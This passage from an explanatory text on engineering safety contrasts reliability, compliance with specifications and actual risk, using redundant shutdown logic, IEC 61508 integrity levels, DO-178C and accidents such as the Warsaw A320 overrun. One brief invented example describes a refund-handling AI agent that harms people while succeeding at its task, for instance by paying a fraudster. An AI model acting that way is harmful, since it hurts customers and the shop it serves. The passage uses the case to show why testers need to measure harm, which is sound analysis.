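0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

But a false trip now needs only one mistaken channel:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.

If both channels must agree to shut the system down, a miss by either one blocks the shutdown, so the system misses a real demand with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. A false trip requires both channels to trip falsely at once, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

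| Arrangement | Misses a real demand | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| Either channel can trip | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Both channels must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |

Which arrangement is more reliable depends on the specified function. If the function is "shut down the plant when the pressure is dangerous", the either-channel version is more reliable by a factor of 199. If it is "keep the plant running unless the pressure is dangerous", the version in which both channels must agree is more reliable by a factor of 39. Mostia's *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, an article for plant engineers, describes the same split in practice. Designs in which one of two channels is enough put the availability of the safety function ahead of the plant's uptime. People at the plant don't consider a safety system reliable if it keeps interrupting production,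 although Mostia blames frequent trips mostly on poor design.

Averaging over dangerous and harmless occasions makes the problem worse, because it can favor the system that misses more dangers. Suppose that in a typical year the pressure becomes dangerous once and fluctuates harmlessly 99 times. The system in which both channels must agree responds correctly on 99.7% of these occasions, while the system in which either channel can act alone does so on only 90.3%. A manager who compares the two percentages will choose the first system, even though it misses a dangerous pressure about once in 50 years and the second would miss one in 10,000 years.

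That last figure depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Leveson's white paper notes that nuclear engineers obtain very low accident probabilities by assuming their barriers fail independently, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption. If both channels run the same program, and a fault in it makes both miss one real demand in 1,000, the either-channel system misses at least ten times as many demands as the table suggests.

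The either-channel design is safer here because a stopped plant is assumed to be harmless, but it is not always safer. Mars Polar Lander used the same kind of logic with three channels. Any one leg could shut down the engines, because the lander might tip over if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown. But a false trip at 40 metres was also fatal. When engineers unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice in a vacuum chamber, three of the six signals were long enough to trigger the fault. If each leg independently has a one-half chance of triggering it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Requiring all three legs to agree would have lowered that chance to 0.125 but caused more missed touchdowns.

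### Where unreliability adds to risk

Engineers who build protective equipment tend to find Leveson's slogan one-sided, with some justification. Bishop (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, a message to a system safety mailing list, agrees that reliable components can form an unsafe system. But he objects that an unreliable component can also make a system unsafe by failing to carry out correct requirements. Safeguards elsewhere in the design can reduce the danger, but the component's failures still matter.

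The shutdown system is the clearest case, because it exists only to prevent harm. If every missed demand leads to an explosion, then

explosions per year = dangerous pressures per year × probability of a miss.

Doubling the probability of a miss doubles the number of explosions. This is why the process industry sets numerical targets for such functions. An argument from "the shutdown system is reliable" to "the risk of an explosion is low" is good here, provided "reliable" refers to misses, shutting down prevents the explosion, and someone has counted the demands.

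The first factor in the formula also depends on reliability, but of ordinary pumps and valves. Mostia points out that fewer failures in the plant mean fewer demands on its safety systems, and so fewer potential incidents. Reliable equipment also needs fewer repairs, so people spend less time near the machinery. His conclusion that "the more reliable a facility is, the safer it is" is too strong, because a plant that switches from the either-channel system to the one in which both must agree will have more uptime but also more explosions.

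Part of the disagreement comes from what "neither necessary nor sufficient" implies. *Relationship of reliability and safety* (Sherwood, 2018), a message on the same list, quotes Stefan Winter's remark that a single counterexample disproves a claim about all possible systems. The shutdown system is such a counterexample to the opposite claim, that no system needs reliability to be safe. Leveson's conclusion therefore leaves open whether reliability is necessary in a given plant. It also doesn't imply that the two properties are uncorrelated, although Sherwood had earlier summarised it that way. Height, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for being good at basketball, but tall people are still better at it on average.

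In the exchange with Bishop, Derek Jones asked whether anyone could put a number on the correlation, which he didn't think was zero. No single number could be right for all systems, since H_fail and H_ok differ so much between them. Nearly all the harm from a parachute comes from failures, while nearly all the harm from the gun in the mall comes from the gun working as designed.

Leveson would probably accept most of this. She objects to using the reliability approach for new and complex systems full of software. She says that in virtually all of the hundreds of accidents she has studied, the system's probabilistic risk assessment had ruled the accident out. But her sample comes from accident reports, which leave out systems that had a similar assessment and no accident, so we can't use it to estimate how often such assessments are right. Fowler and Pierce take a more moderate view in *Safety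 Engineering*. They say that standards in some industries have encouraged safety assessments that treat safety as fundamentally a matter of reliability, which they consider far too narrow.

### Reliable and harmful AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers have to repeat each task to measure its reliability. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success, the agent will succeed ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

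To measure harm, the tester has to record something besides success or failure for every run, including the successful ones. In an invented example, two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests for a shop, and a run counts as a success if the agent pays the refund as requested.

| Outcome of the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no harm | 935 | 798 |
| Success, harm | 15 | 2 |
| No success, no harm | 40 | 199 |
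| No success, harm | 10 | 1 |

Agent A is more reliable than agent B, with a success rate of 95% compared with 80%. But A does harm in 25 runs, while B, which passes doubtful requests to the shop's staff, does harm in 3. In 15 of A's harmful runs, it does what it was asked to do, such as sending a customer's refund to a fraudster who requested it. Fixing all of A's failures would raise its success rate to 100% but would not prevent those 15 harmful runs.

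The shop can't compare the risks from these counts alone, because one of B's three harmful runs might have done more harm than all of A's combined. It would also need to know how often its staff make mistakes with the 200 requests that B did not complete.

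## Safety integrity levels read as statements about risk

A *safety function* is an action that prevents a specific harmful event, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For protective equipment such as a chemical plant's shutdown system, engineers can derive a reliability target from the risk people accept. IEC 61508 sorts these targets into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each level sets how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorously developers must build it.

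A safety integrity level (SIL) starts from a decision about risk at one plant, but its meaning changes several times before a manufacturer prints "SIL 3" on the box of a valve. A plant manager who sees that label could easily mistake it for a grade of safety.

| Stage | What "SIL 3" means at this stage | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sets a tolerable rate of explosions | Nothing yet | Other accidents are rare |
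| Engineers work out the risk reduction needed | The function must make explosions 1,000 to 10,000 times rarer | The same reduction will be enough if the plant changes |
| They convert it into a target probability of failure | The function should miss fewer than one dangerous pressure in 1,000 | The finished function meets the target |
| Developers follow the methods for that target | The team worked the way the standard requires for SIL 3 | The software fails as rarely as the target requires |
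| A manufacturer labels a part | The part's development was rigorous enough for a SIL 3 function | A function that contains the part reaches SIL 3 |

### From an accident rate to a target

Suppose the owner tolerates 0.0001 explosions a year from excess pressure, or one in 10,000 years. The pressure becomes dangerous 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and each time the vessel explodes unless the function closes the valve. The function therefore has to make explosions 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000 times rarer. Engineers call each occasion when the function has to act a *demand*, and the highest acceptable *probability of failure on demand* is

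p = tolerable accident rate / demand rate = 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005.

They can then look up the level in one of two tables in IEC 61508. One covers functions with no more than one demand a year, and the other covers functions that have to act more often or continuously. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) reproduces both tables from the first edition, and later editions keep the same bands.

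| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one, and a value of 0.0005 is in SIL 3. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours (8,760). A function that gets one demand a year and misses one in 1,000 fails dangerously about once in ten million hours, so these two rates mark the same boundary in their respective columns.

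Both columns count only dangerous failures. At this plant a false trip stops production but hurts nobody, so it doesn't add to p. Redmill complains that engineers often skip the analysis that separates dangerous failures from harmless ones, and then use the level as a grade of general reliability. This makes systems more expensive than they need to be. According to Abbott Risk Consulting's railway guidance, *Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a customer who demands SIL 4 to get a system that rarely stops may get one that stops more often, because the extra monitoring circuits can also fail and shut down a healthy system.

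### What the target leaves out

The probability p describes the function, but the risk also depends on how often the pressure becomes dangerous. If the owner speeds up production and this happens once a year, the function is still SIL 3 because p has not changed, but it now allows 1 × 0.0005 = 0.0005 explosions a year, five times the tolerable rate.

Engineers who repeat the derivation but look only at the level won't see the problem. The function now needs a p of 0.0001, which is the lower limit of the SIL 3 band, so the plant still needs a SIL 3 function and has one, even though explosions are five times too frequent. Each band covers a factor of ten, so engineers lose information when they replace 0.0005 with "SIL 3". Redmill and Abbott Risk Consulting both point out that a specification can state the number instead.

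The calculation also covers only one hazard. Suppose that corroded pipes at the plant release toxic gas 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. This happens at normal pressure, so the shutdown function never acts. At the original demand rate, the plant has

0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021

serious accidents a year, and 95% of them are gas releases. If the owner buys a SIL 4 function with a p of 0.00005, the total falls to 0.00201, an improvement of about 4%. Replacing some pipes would probably help more.

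A protective system can itself create a hazard. Redmill gives the example of a system that detects and smothers fires. A false alarm in a nightclub may cause a rush to leave in which people get hurt, and releasing the smothering agent into a crowded room endangers everyone there although nothing is burning. He found that most advice on SILs ignored this possibility. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition excludes hazards from the protective equipment itself, such as electric shock, so a safety case must address those separately.

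Even the tolerable rate from which the SIL is derived may not determine what risk is acceptable. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and engineers often learn what is practicable only during design, after they have fixed the SIL. If they then find that a cheap second sensor would prevent half of the remaining explosions, they may have to fit it even though the function already meets its target. Redmill considered this conflict unresolved and called for research on it.

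### From a target to a set of methods

Engineers can estimate p for valves and relays from their failure records and compare it with the target. Software itself has only systematic faults, and usually nobody can measure how often they will cause a dangerous failure. The standard therefore also uses the level to determine how developers must work. Redmill describes SIL 1 as basic good practice: a quality system, documented decisions, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour. The European railway standards, for example, grade individual techniques at each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended.

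"SIL 3" used to describe how the function should perform, and now it describes how people developed it. IEC's draft openly permits an inference from development back to performance. According to its introduction, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but developers who have met all the standard's requirements may claim that the target "can be considered to be achieved". The draft justifies the requirements by industry experience and judgement. "Considered" is an important qualification, and it is easy to lose when someone summarises the result as "the function achieves SIL 3".

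Redmill rejects that summary for systems that depend on software or complex electronics. He treats SILs as targets, and argues that following the prescribed methods doesn't necessarily achieve them and that nobody could prove it had in a particular case. He repeats a warning that Hamilton and Rees gave a year earlier about a false argument: the specification called for a SIL X system, the team used the methods prescribed for that level, so the finished product is a SIL X system. This equivocates on "SIL X system", which means a system with a certain target in the first premise and a system that meets that target in the conclusion. In Hamilton and Rees's corrected version, the conclusion is only that the work has produced the appropriate evidence and that an assessment has confirmed the team followed the process. Redmill accepts that such evidence should increase confidence in the software,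 but says it usually falls short of showing that the function meets its target.

The railway table links tolerable rates of hazardous failure to levels, using the same figures as the right-hand column above. Abbott Risk Consulting blocks the false argument with the rule that engineers should read the table only from the rate to the level. Reading it the other way would be like estimating how often burglars will get into a house from the price of its lock. The owner may have chosen an expensive lock because a burglary would be costly, but the price doesn't show how well the lock works. A system developed to SIL 2 may perform as well as SIL 4 requires, and one developed to SIL 4 may perform only as well as SIL 2 requires, which the guidance rightly calls dangerous.

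### The case for graded rigour

Defenders of SILs can reply that developers have to decide how much care a piece of software needs and can't wait for measurements. By Abbott Risk Consulting's rule of thumb, claiming a given mean time between hazardous failures requires a failure-free record at least three times as long. For a continuous SIL 3 function, that is at least 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for a single unit. Meanwhile, it makes sense to take more care where a failure would do more harm. Surgeons, for example, would be right to scrub for longer than cooks even if nobody knew how many infections each extra minute prevents.

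Some railway engineers go further and use the worst failure rate in a level's band as an estimate for software built to that level. The railway software standard, EN 50128, does not support this practice. Abbott Risk Consulting nevertheless finds it "not … an unreasonable approach", because people would challenge the standard if its methods routinely produced software that failed more often than that rate. The consultancy also wants test results to support the estimate, since system testing should reveal few or no errors.

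The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone would notice the extra failures. Suppose railways operate 10,000 copies of a SIL 3 door controller for 5,000 hours a year each. At the worst rate in the band, 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would see five dangerous failures a year. If the software were ten times worse, they would see 50, and somebody would investigate.

The plant's shutdown function, by contrast, should miss one demand in 10,000 years. If it were ten times worse, it would miss one in 1,000 years, and the plant would probably close before anyone noticed. Even an operator with 100 such plants would see only one miss per decade instead of one per century. The argument from a lack of complaints therefore works much better for mass-produced equipment in constant use than for protection that rarely has to act. It is a good argument for grading the effort, but it gives less support to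 the failure rates listed next to the grades.

### From methods to a label

Redmill objects to phrases such as "this is a SIL 3 pump". A pump on a shelf isn't protecting anyone from a particular hazard and has no demand rate, so nobody can derive a SIL for it. Abbott Risk Consulting recommends saying that a product can perform a SIL 2 function in a specific application, not that it is SIL 2. According to IEC's draft, developers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this doesn't provide a final SIL statement for the part.

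Labels do have a legitimate use, because a buyer can't inspect every supplier's development process. A safety function in a chemical plant is a loop in which a sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit determines the response, and a final element, usually a valve, carries it out. According to Coleman's *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions*, a SIL 3 certificate indicates that a device is suitable for a SIL 3 loop, provided that the whole loop has a low enough probability of failure and enough redundancy. Coleman is a marketing manager at Emerson, which sells such equipment, but her article warns buyers against relying on certificates alone.

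Suppose that the sensor, the logic unit and the valve each have a p of 0.0005, comfortably within the SIL 3 band. The loop fails if any of them fails, so its p is about

3 × 0.0005 = 0.0015,

which is in the SIL 2 band. At 0.2 demands a year, the plant can expect 0.0003 explosions a year, three times the tolerable rate, although every box said SIL 3.

Maintenance matters as well. A shutdown valve may stay open for years while deposits build up inside it, and staff discover that it is stuck only when they test it or when the pressure becomes dangerous. Coleman cites offshore industry data in which final elements account for at least half of the dangerous undetected failures in a loop. If a valve gets stuck at a constant low rate λ and staff test it every T years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

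p ≈ λT/2.

With λ = 0.001 per year and yearly tests, p is 0.0005. If the plant tests only every five years to save money, p rises to 0.0025, which is in the SIL 2 range, even though the valve and its certificate haven't changed.

Coleman also describes a SIL as both measuring the risk reduction required and representing the risk reduction achieved. This usage is common in her industry and makes "the function is SIL 3" ambiguous. Redmill advises asking whether such a claim is a guarantee of a failure rate, an estimate or assumption about it, or only a description of the development process.

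When a manufacturer moves a system to a new application, a different property may also matter there, even if both applications require the same SIL. Redmill notes that short interruptions to an emergency communications link may be harmless as long as the link is available most of the time. He contrasts this with an air traffic control system that crashed during a test after a momentary loss of power. Restarting and recalibrating it took about an hour, during which the controllers had no radar and could talk to pilots only over an antiquated radio system. Quick recovery was essential there, but a SIL doesn't indicate how quickly a system recovers.

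### Levels in other standards

The same number can also come from different calculations. Redmill compared IEC 61508 with a 1994 guideline from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) and with the 1996 edition of the British military's Defence Standard 00-56. The table adds the current schemes for cars and for aircraft software.

| Standard | What determines the level | Failure rate at the strictest level |
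|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | The risk reduction needed | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| MISRA guideline | How well the people in the vehicle could control it after a failure | "Extremely improbable", without a number |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | The severity of the accident and, for a second function, how likely the first is to fail | Developers may claim nothing better than "remote" |
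| ISO 26262 (cars) | Severity, exposure and controllability | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour, for random hardware failures only |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | The severity of a failure's effect on the aircraft | None |

Under IEC 61508, the plant's shutdown function needs only SIL 3 because dangerous pressures are rare. Under the 1996 defence standard, it would need SIL 4 however rare dangerous pressures were, if an explosion counted as catastrophic and nothing else prevented it.

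Standards also have different rules for combining levels. In a discussion about IEC 61508, someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The defence standard let developers combine lower-level components into a higher-level function under strict conditions, such as independence, but IEC 61508 had no such rule at the time.

Automotive safety integrity levels run from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where this could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A failure that matters only on icy roads can therefore get a lower level than one with the same consequences on any road. This is closer to a rating of risk than the MISRA scheme was, but it rates the hazardous event before engineers have designed the protection, not the risk that remains afterwards.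 (Abbott Risk Consulting attributes what is essentially the old MISRA scheme to ISO 26262, in a document that warns readers about confusion between standards.)

Aircraft software has levels from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which of DO-178C's objectives developers have to meet. According to the standard, developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for it, so safety engineers can't enter "Level A" into a calculation as if it were a hardware failure rate. The standard doesn't assign probabilities to the levels, but a passenger might still take "Level A software" to mean "very safe software".

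### The current edition and AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, from IEC (2010), is still in force in October 2026. *Standards Development*, a page by the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date of the third. The changes that IEC lists include a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the *systematic capability* that developers have achieved, which is a grade for their protection against systematic faults. This separates two of the meanings of "SIL 3", but people can still use one label for both.

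The third edition will also say which kinds of AI it covers. It relies on a classification from an ISO and IEC technical report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Class I is AI technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, partly because developers define their behaviour largely through data, whereas the older methods assume a written specification. The ordinary software libraries that run these models may be in Class I.

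The draft of IEC 61508 applies to Class I algorithms, and to Class II if developers also follow a companion specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 3 of that specification, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The IEC 61508 draft does not cover Class III algorithms, but a note allows developers to apply SILs to the *hardware* that runs any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a neural network on a "SIL 3 platform" with no basis for a SIL claim about what the network does.

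ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) helps developers argue for the absence of unreasonable risk, so the argument's conclusion is about risk rather than a level. The report the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted also shows why a level for the safety function alone would not be enough. It has a category for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how many demands the function receives. If the chemical plant's owner installs an AI controller that raises output and lets the pressure become dangerous once a year instead of once in five years, explosions become five times as frequent even though the shutdown function still meets SIL 3.

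## When "safe" means compliant with requirements

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from checking a product, or the work that went into it, against a written rule, which may be a standard, a law or the product's own specification. For example, an auditor may check whether a team followed the methods for SIL 3. These checks usually have a definite answer, so people easily treat "it complies" as if it meant "it is safe". But a product can comply and still hurt someone if the people who wrote the rule overlooked a hazard, as with the infusion pump that delivered whatever rate the nurse entered.

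### Three claims about compliance

Suppose the specification for the warehouse robot requires it to stop within half a metre of detecting a person and to stay away from the edge of the stairs. People who call the robot safe because it is "compliant" may be relying on any of these claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What else must be true for the risk to be low |
|---|---|---|
| The robot meets its specification | Measured stopping distances, trials at the stairs | The specification controls every significant hazard in this warehouse |
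| The specification controls every significant hazard | Hazard analysis, accident records, observation of staff at work | The robot meets the specification, in the warehouse as well as in trials |
| The developer followed a standard | An audit of documents and working methods | Following the standard leads to both of the above, or similar robots developed this way have rarely hurt anyone in similar warehouses |

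A safety argument has to show both that the robot meets its specification and that the specification is adequate. A robot that brakes hard enough to stop within half a metre would meet the specification above, but it may throw a crate off its platform onto the person it stopped for. Even an excellent specification won't protect anyone if the robot can't meet it because its brakes are worn.

An audit of the developer can support a claim about risk if similar robots developed under the same standard have a good accident record, even though the audit covers neither the robot's behaviour nor the warehouse. Someone making this argument needs that record but doesn't need to know why the standard works.

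### Why better compliance may hardly lower the risk

The probability of an accident can be split by compliance, much as the robot's risk was split by failure. If "compliant" means that a product meets its specification, the probability for a year of use is

P(accident) = P(accident | compliant) × P(compliant) + P(accident | not compliant) × P(not compliant).

Suppose that a compliant product has an accident with probability 0.00001 and a non-compliant one with probability 0.01. If one product in 1,000 fails to comply, the total is

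0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002.

Now suppose the developer pays for much better testing, and only one product in a million fails to comply. The total becomes

0.00001 × 0.999999 + 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00001.

Non-compliance is 1,000 times rarer, but the risk has only halved. Even perfect compliance would leave a risk of 0.00001, because that risk comes from hazards the specification doesn't control. If the developer also finds and controls nine-tenths of those, the risk falls to about 0.000001, a twentieth of the original risk.

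The priorities are different for a careless developer. If one product in ten fails to comply, the risk is about 0.001, and reducing that failure rate to one in 1,000 makes accidents 50 times rarer. So it matters a lot which term is larger. Tests against the specification can't determine this because they only provide evidence about P(compliant). Estimating P(accident | compliant) requires hazard analysis or experience in use.

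### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft was serviceable, but its main braking devices did not work for nine seconds after it first touched the runway.

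An A320 has three ways to slow down on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers could cause a catastrophe if they deployed in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until it detected a landing:

- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
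- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

(The commission describes the wheel brakes in two ways. One passage makes them depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots, and another on 80% of a computed reference speed. Either way, the wheels had to be turning.)

Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots approached faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against the crosswind they expected. By then a storm front had arrived, and they had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, over the limit of 10. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the brakes, but they did nothing, and he asked his colleague to help. Neither could override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The left leg registered contact nine seconds after the right, with 1,275 metres of runway left. The spoilers and reversers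 then deployed as designed, but the aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it left the runway.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main legs took 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each. On these figures, the aircraft could not have met that condition until it slowed to about 143 knots, even with its wings level. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not extend until the wheels were carrying more weight. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and did not spin up.

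The software did exactly what its specification required. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, trace the problem to the step from a valid high-level requirement, not to deploy these devices until the aircraft is on the ground, to the detailed conditions in the software. (They give the load as 12 tons on each leg, which looks like the total for both.) In their view, the conditions did not preserve the requirement's intent. But as they word the requirement, the software met that too, since nothing deployed in the air. What the designers also needed was the converse:

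- If the devices deploy, the aircraft is on the ground.
- If the aircraft is on the ground and the crew selects the devices, they deploy.

Stricter conditions make the first rule easier to satisfy and the second harder. The designers of the chemical plant's shutdown system faced a similar trade-off between missed demands and false trips.

Other factors besides the logic contributed to the accident. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could still have abandoned the landing, but said the braking design and gaps in the operations manual had affected their actions. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. With logic that accepted one main leg and the nose wheel, it would have needed 2,745 metres and stopped just before the end of the runway. His lower figure of 2,510 metres for the same logic also assumes no sliding on water. If the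 crew had flown no more than 20 knots above the normal approach speed, the aircraft would have needed 2,700 metres. Leyman declined to single out one cause, which seems right, because several changes would each have prevented the overrun.

He also found that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add up to 15 knots when they expected sudden changes of wind, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of only 3 knots in gusty weather. So whether the specification controlled the hazard depended partly on how much speed an airline's manual let pilots add, and no test of the software against its specification would have included that number.

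### What DO-178C establishes

The American regulation on aircraft systems requires failures that could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. This requirement is about risk, and the regulation doesn't mention software. Regulators accept compliance with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, as a way for the software to meet the requirement.

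Rushby explains how the work is divided. System engineers analyse the hazards, following separate guidelines called ARP 4754A and ARP 4761, and write system requirements for each function that software will carry out. Their job is to make sure that the function will be safe if the software meets those requirements. DO-178C then covers the software team's job, which is to show that the code implements the system requirements correctly. The complete argument is

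the system requirements are enough for safety, and the code meets them, so the function is safe.

DO-178C supports only the premise about the code. A team that applied it to the A320's braking logic would check that the spoilers extend under the specified conditions. The system engineers would have to judge whether those conditions suit a flooded runway. But if the software developers add requirements of their own, they must report them to the system engineers for a safety assessment.

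The standard leaves most of this argument unstated, and Michael Holloway of NASA has tried to write it down. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, he began by asking which assumptions underlie the guidance and what claims it contains about test coverage. Holloway (2015) quotes the standard's stated purpose in *Explicate '78*, which is to help people produce software that "performs its intended function" with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy regulators. The A320's software also performed its intended function, so meeting that part of the purpose does not guarantee safety.

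Rushby reconstructed a smaller piece, the review of the software's high-level requirements. He takes the review's purpose to be showing that the software requirements correctly specify everything in the system requirements and contain nothing else. Seven of DO-178C's objectives apply to this step, but only two seem to support those claims directly. He interprets the others as ways of increasing confidence, such as checking that the requirements are consistent and that the aircraft's computer can run software that meets them. The last check mattered a great deal in a Space Shuttle project he worked on, where the requirements for choosing which thrusters to fire included a triple loop copied from a simulation. Reviewers discovered only after many months that the Shuttle's old computers could not run it in the few milliseconds available.

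His attempt also revealed an ambiguity. One objective is titled "HLR are traceable to SR", where HLR are the software's high-level requirements and SR the system requirements. The title suggests checking that every software requirement comes from a system requirement, which would catch unwanted extra functions. The explanation underneath describes the reverse check, that every system requirement is included in the software requirements. A team could do only one of these checks and report in good faith that it had met the objective.

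A claim that software is "compliant" also needs to state the software's level, because the objectives depend on it. DO-178B, the previous edition, had 66 objectives for level A and 28 for level D.

### Four principles and one more

Hawkins and colleagues looked for what software safety standards in different industries have in common, and arrived at four principles:

1. Developers define software safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to hazards in the whole system.
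2. They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Developers identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.

"Principle 4+1" applies to all the other principles. The more the software contributes to the system's risk, the more confidence developers need that they have followed those principles. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, a computerised system and an independent hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor. Because the hard-wired system offers protection if the computer fails, the engineers could accept somewhat weaker evidence for the software. Integrity levels such as SILs apply the same idea.

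Only Principle 3 is about whether the product complies. Principles 1 and 2 concern the quality of the requirements, and Principle 4 covers dangers that come from the design itself. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its pilots false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. But after a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty, so when a backup also failed, the software used the bad data again. The pilots switched off the autopilot, relied on air traffic control, and returned safely to Perth.

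Developers can use the principles to check a safety case for missing premises. A safety case that contains only test results against requirements has evidence for Principle 3 but still needs evidence for the others. The hardest part is knowing when you have found every hazard, and the principles provide no method for that.

### Has faulty code ever been to blame?

Leveson would put most of the effort into requirements. She has written that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She accepts that such an accident is possible.

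Hawkins and colleagues describe a possible counterexample from the first Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. One reason was that the software lost precision when it converted numbers between formats, and the error grew over time. Hawkins and colleagues class this as a mistake that developers introduced while designing and writing the software.

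Whether this accident refutes Leveson depends on what the software was required to do. If the requirements called for accurate tracking for as long as the battery was switched on, the code violated a good requirement and she is wrong about this case. If they didn't specify how long the tracking had to stay accurate, she can say they were incomplete. But after any accident, somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it, such as "the software shall not lose precision when it converts numbers". If omitting such a requirement makes the requirements incomplete, no accident could count against her claim. A fair test requires deciding what complete requirements must contain before looking at the accident. One reasonable rule is that they must state everything the outside world needs from the software, but not how to do the arithmetic.

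Mars Polar Lander is a difficult case for a different reason, because its code violated the system requirements but met the software specification. Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate inadequate testing, although they also mention inadequate requirements.

Infusion pumps may be another example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of "key bounce", in which the software reads one keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may get 100. A misplaced decimal point can cause the same tenfold overdose, but with key bounce the pump fails to deliver the rate the nurse entered. Hawkins and colleagues don't link key bounce to a particular injury. The FDA received 56,000 reports of pump problems from 2005 to 2009, about 1% of which were of deaths, but these cover every kind of problem.

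Leveson's observation may still be roughly right for the accidents she has studied. Teams that write critical software test it heavily against its requirements, so non-compliance is rare and most of the remaining accidents come from flaws in the requirements. This testing remains valuable, since without it more accidents would come from non-compliance.

### What standards remember

Defenders of detailed rules can also point to boilers. In the nineteenth century, engineering societies studied why steam boilers exploded and turned what they learned into codes of practice. Rushby cites figures from a study of British boiler laws showing that explosions fell from 561 in 1866–1875 to 317 in 1886–1895, and deaths from 636 to 185, even though factories had moved to much higher pressures. The figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of better technology, but rules could spread some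 of that technology, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

A safety rule can record a hazard that somebody has already discovered. In 1862, a beam broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two exits. A mine owner who complies protects miners from this hazard even without knowing about Hartley, whereas one who starts a hazard analysis from scratch has to think of the broken beam. Compliance with a mature standard is therefore some evidence that the requirements cover the known hazards, as well as evidence of careful work.

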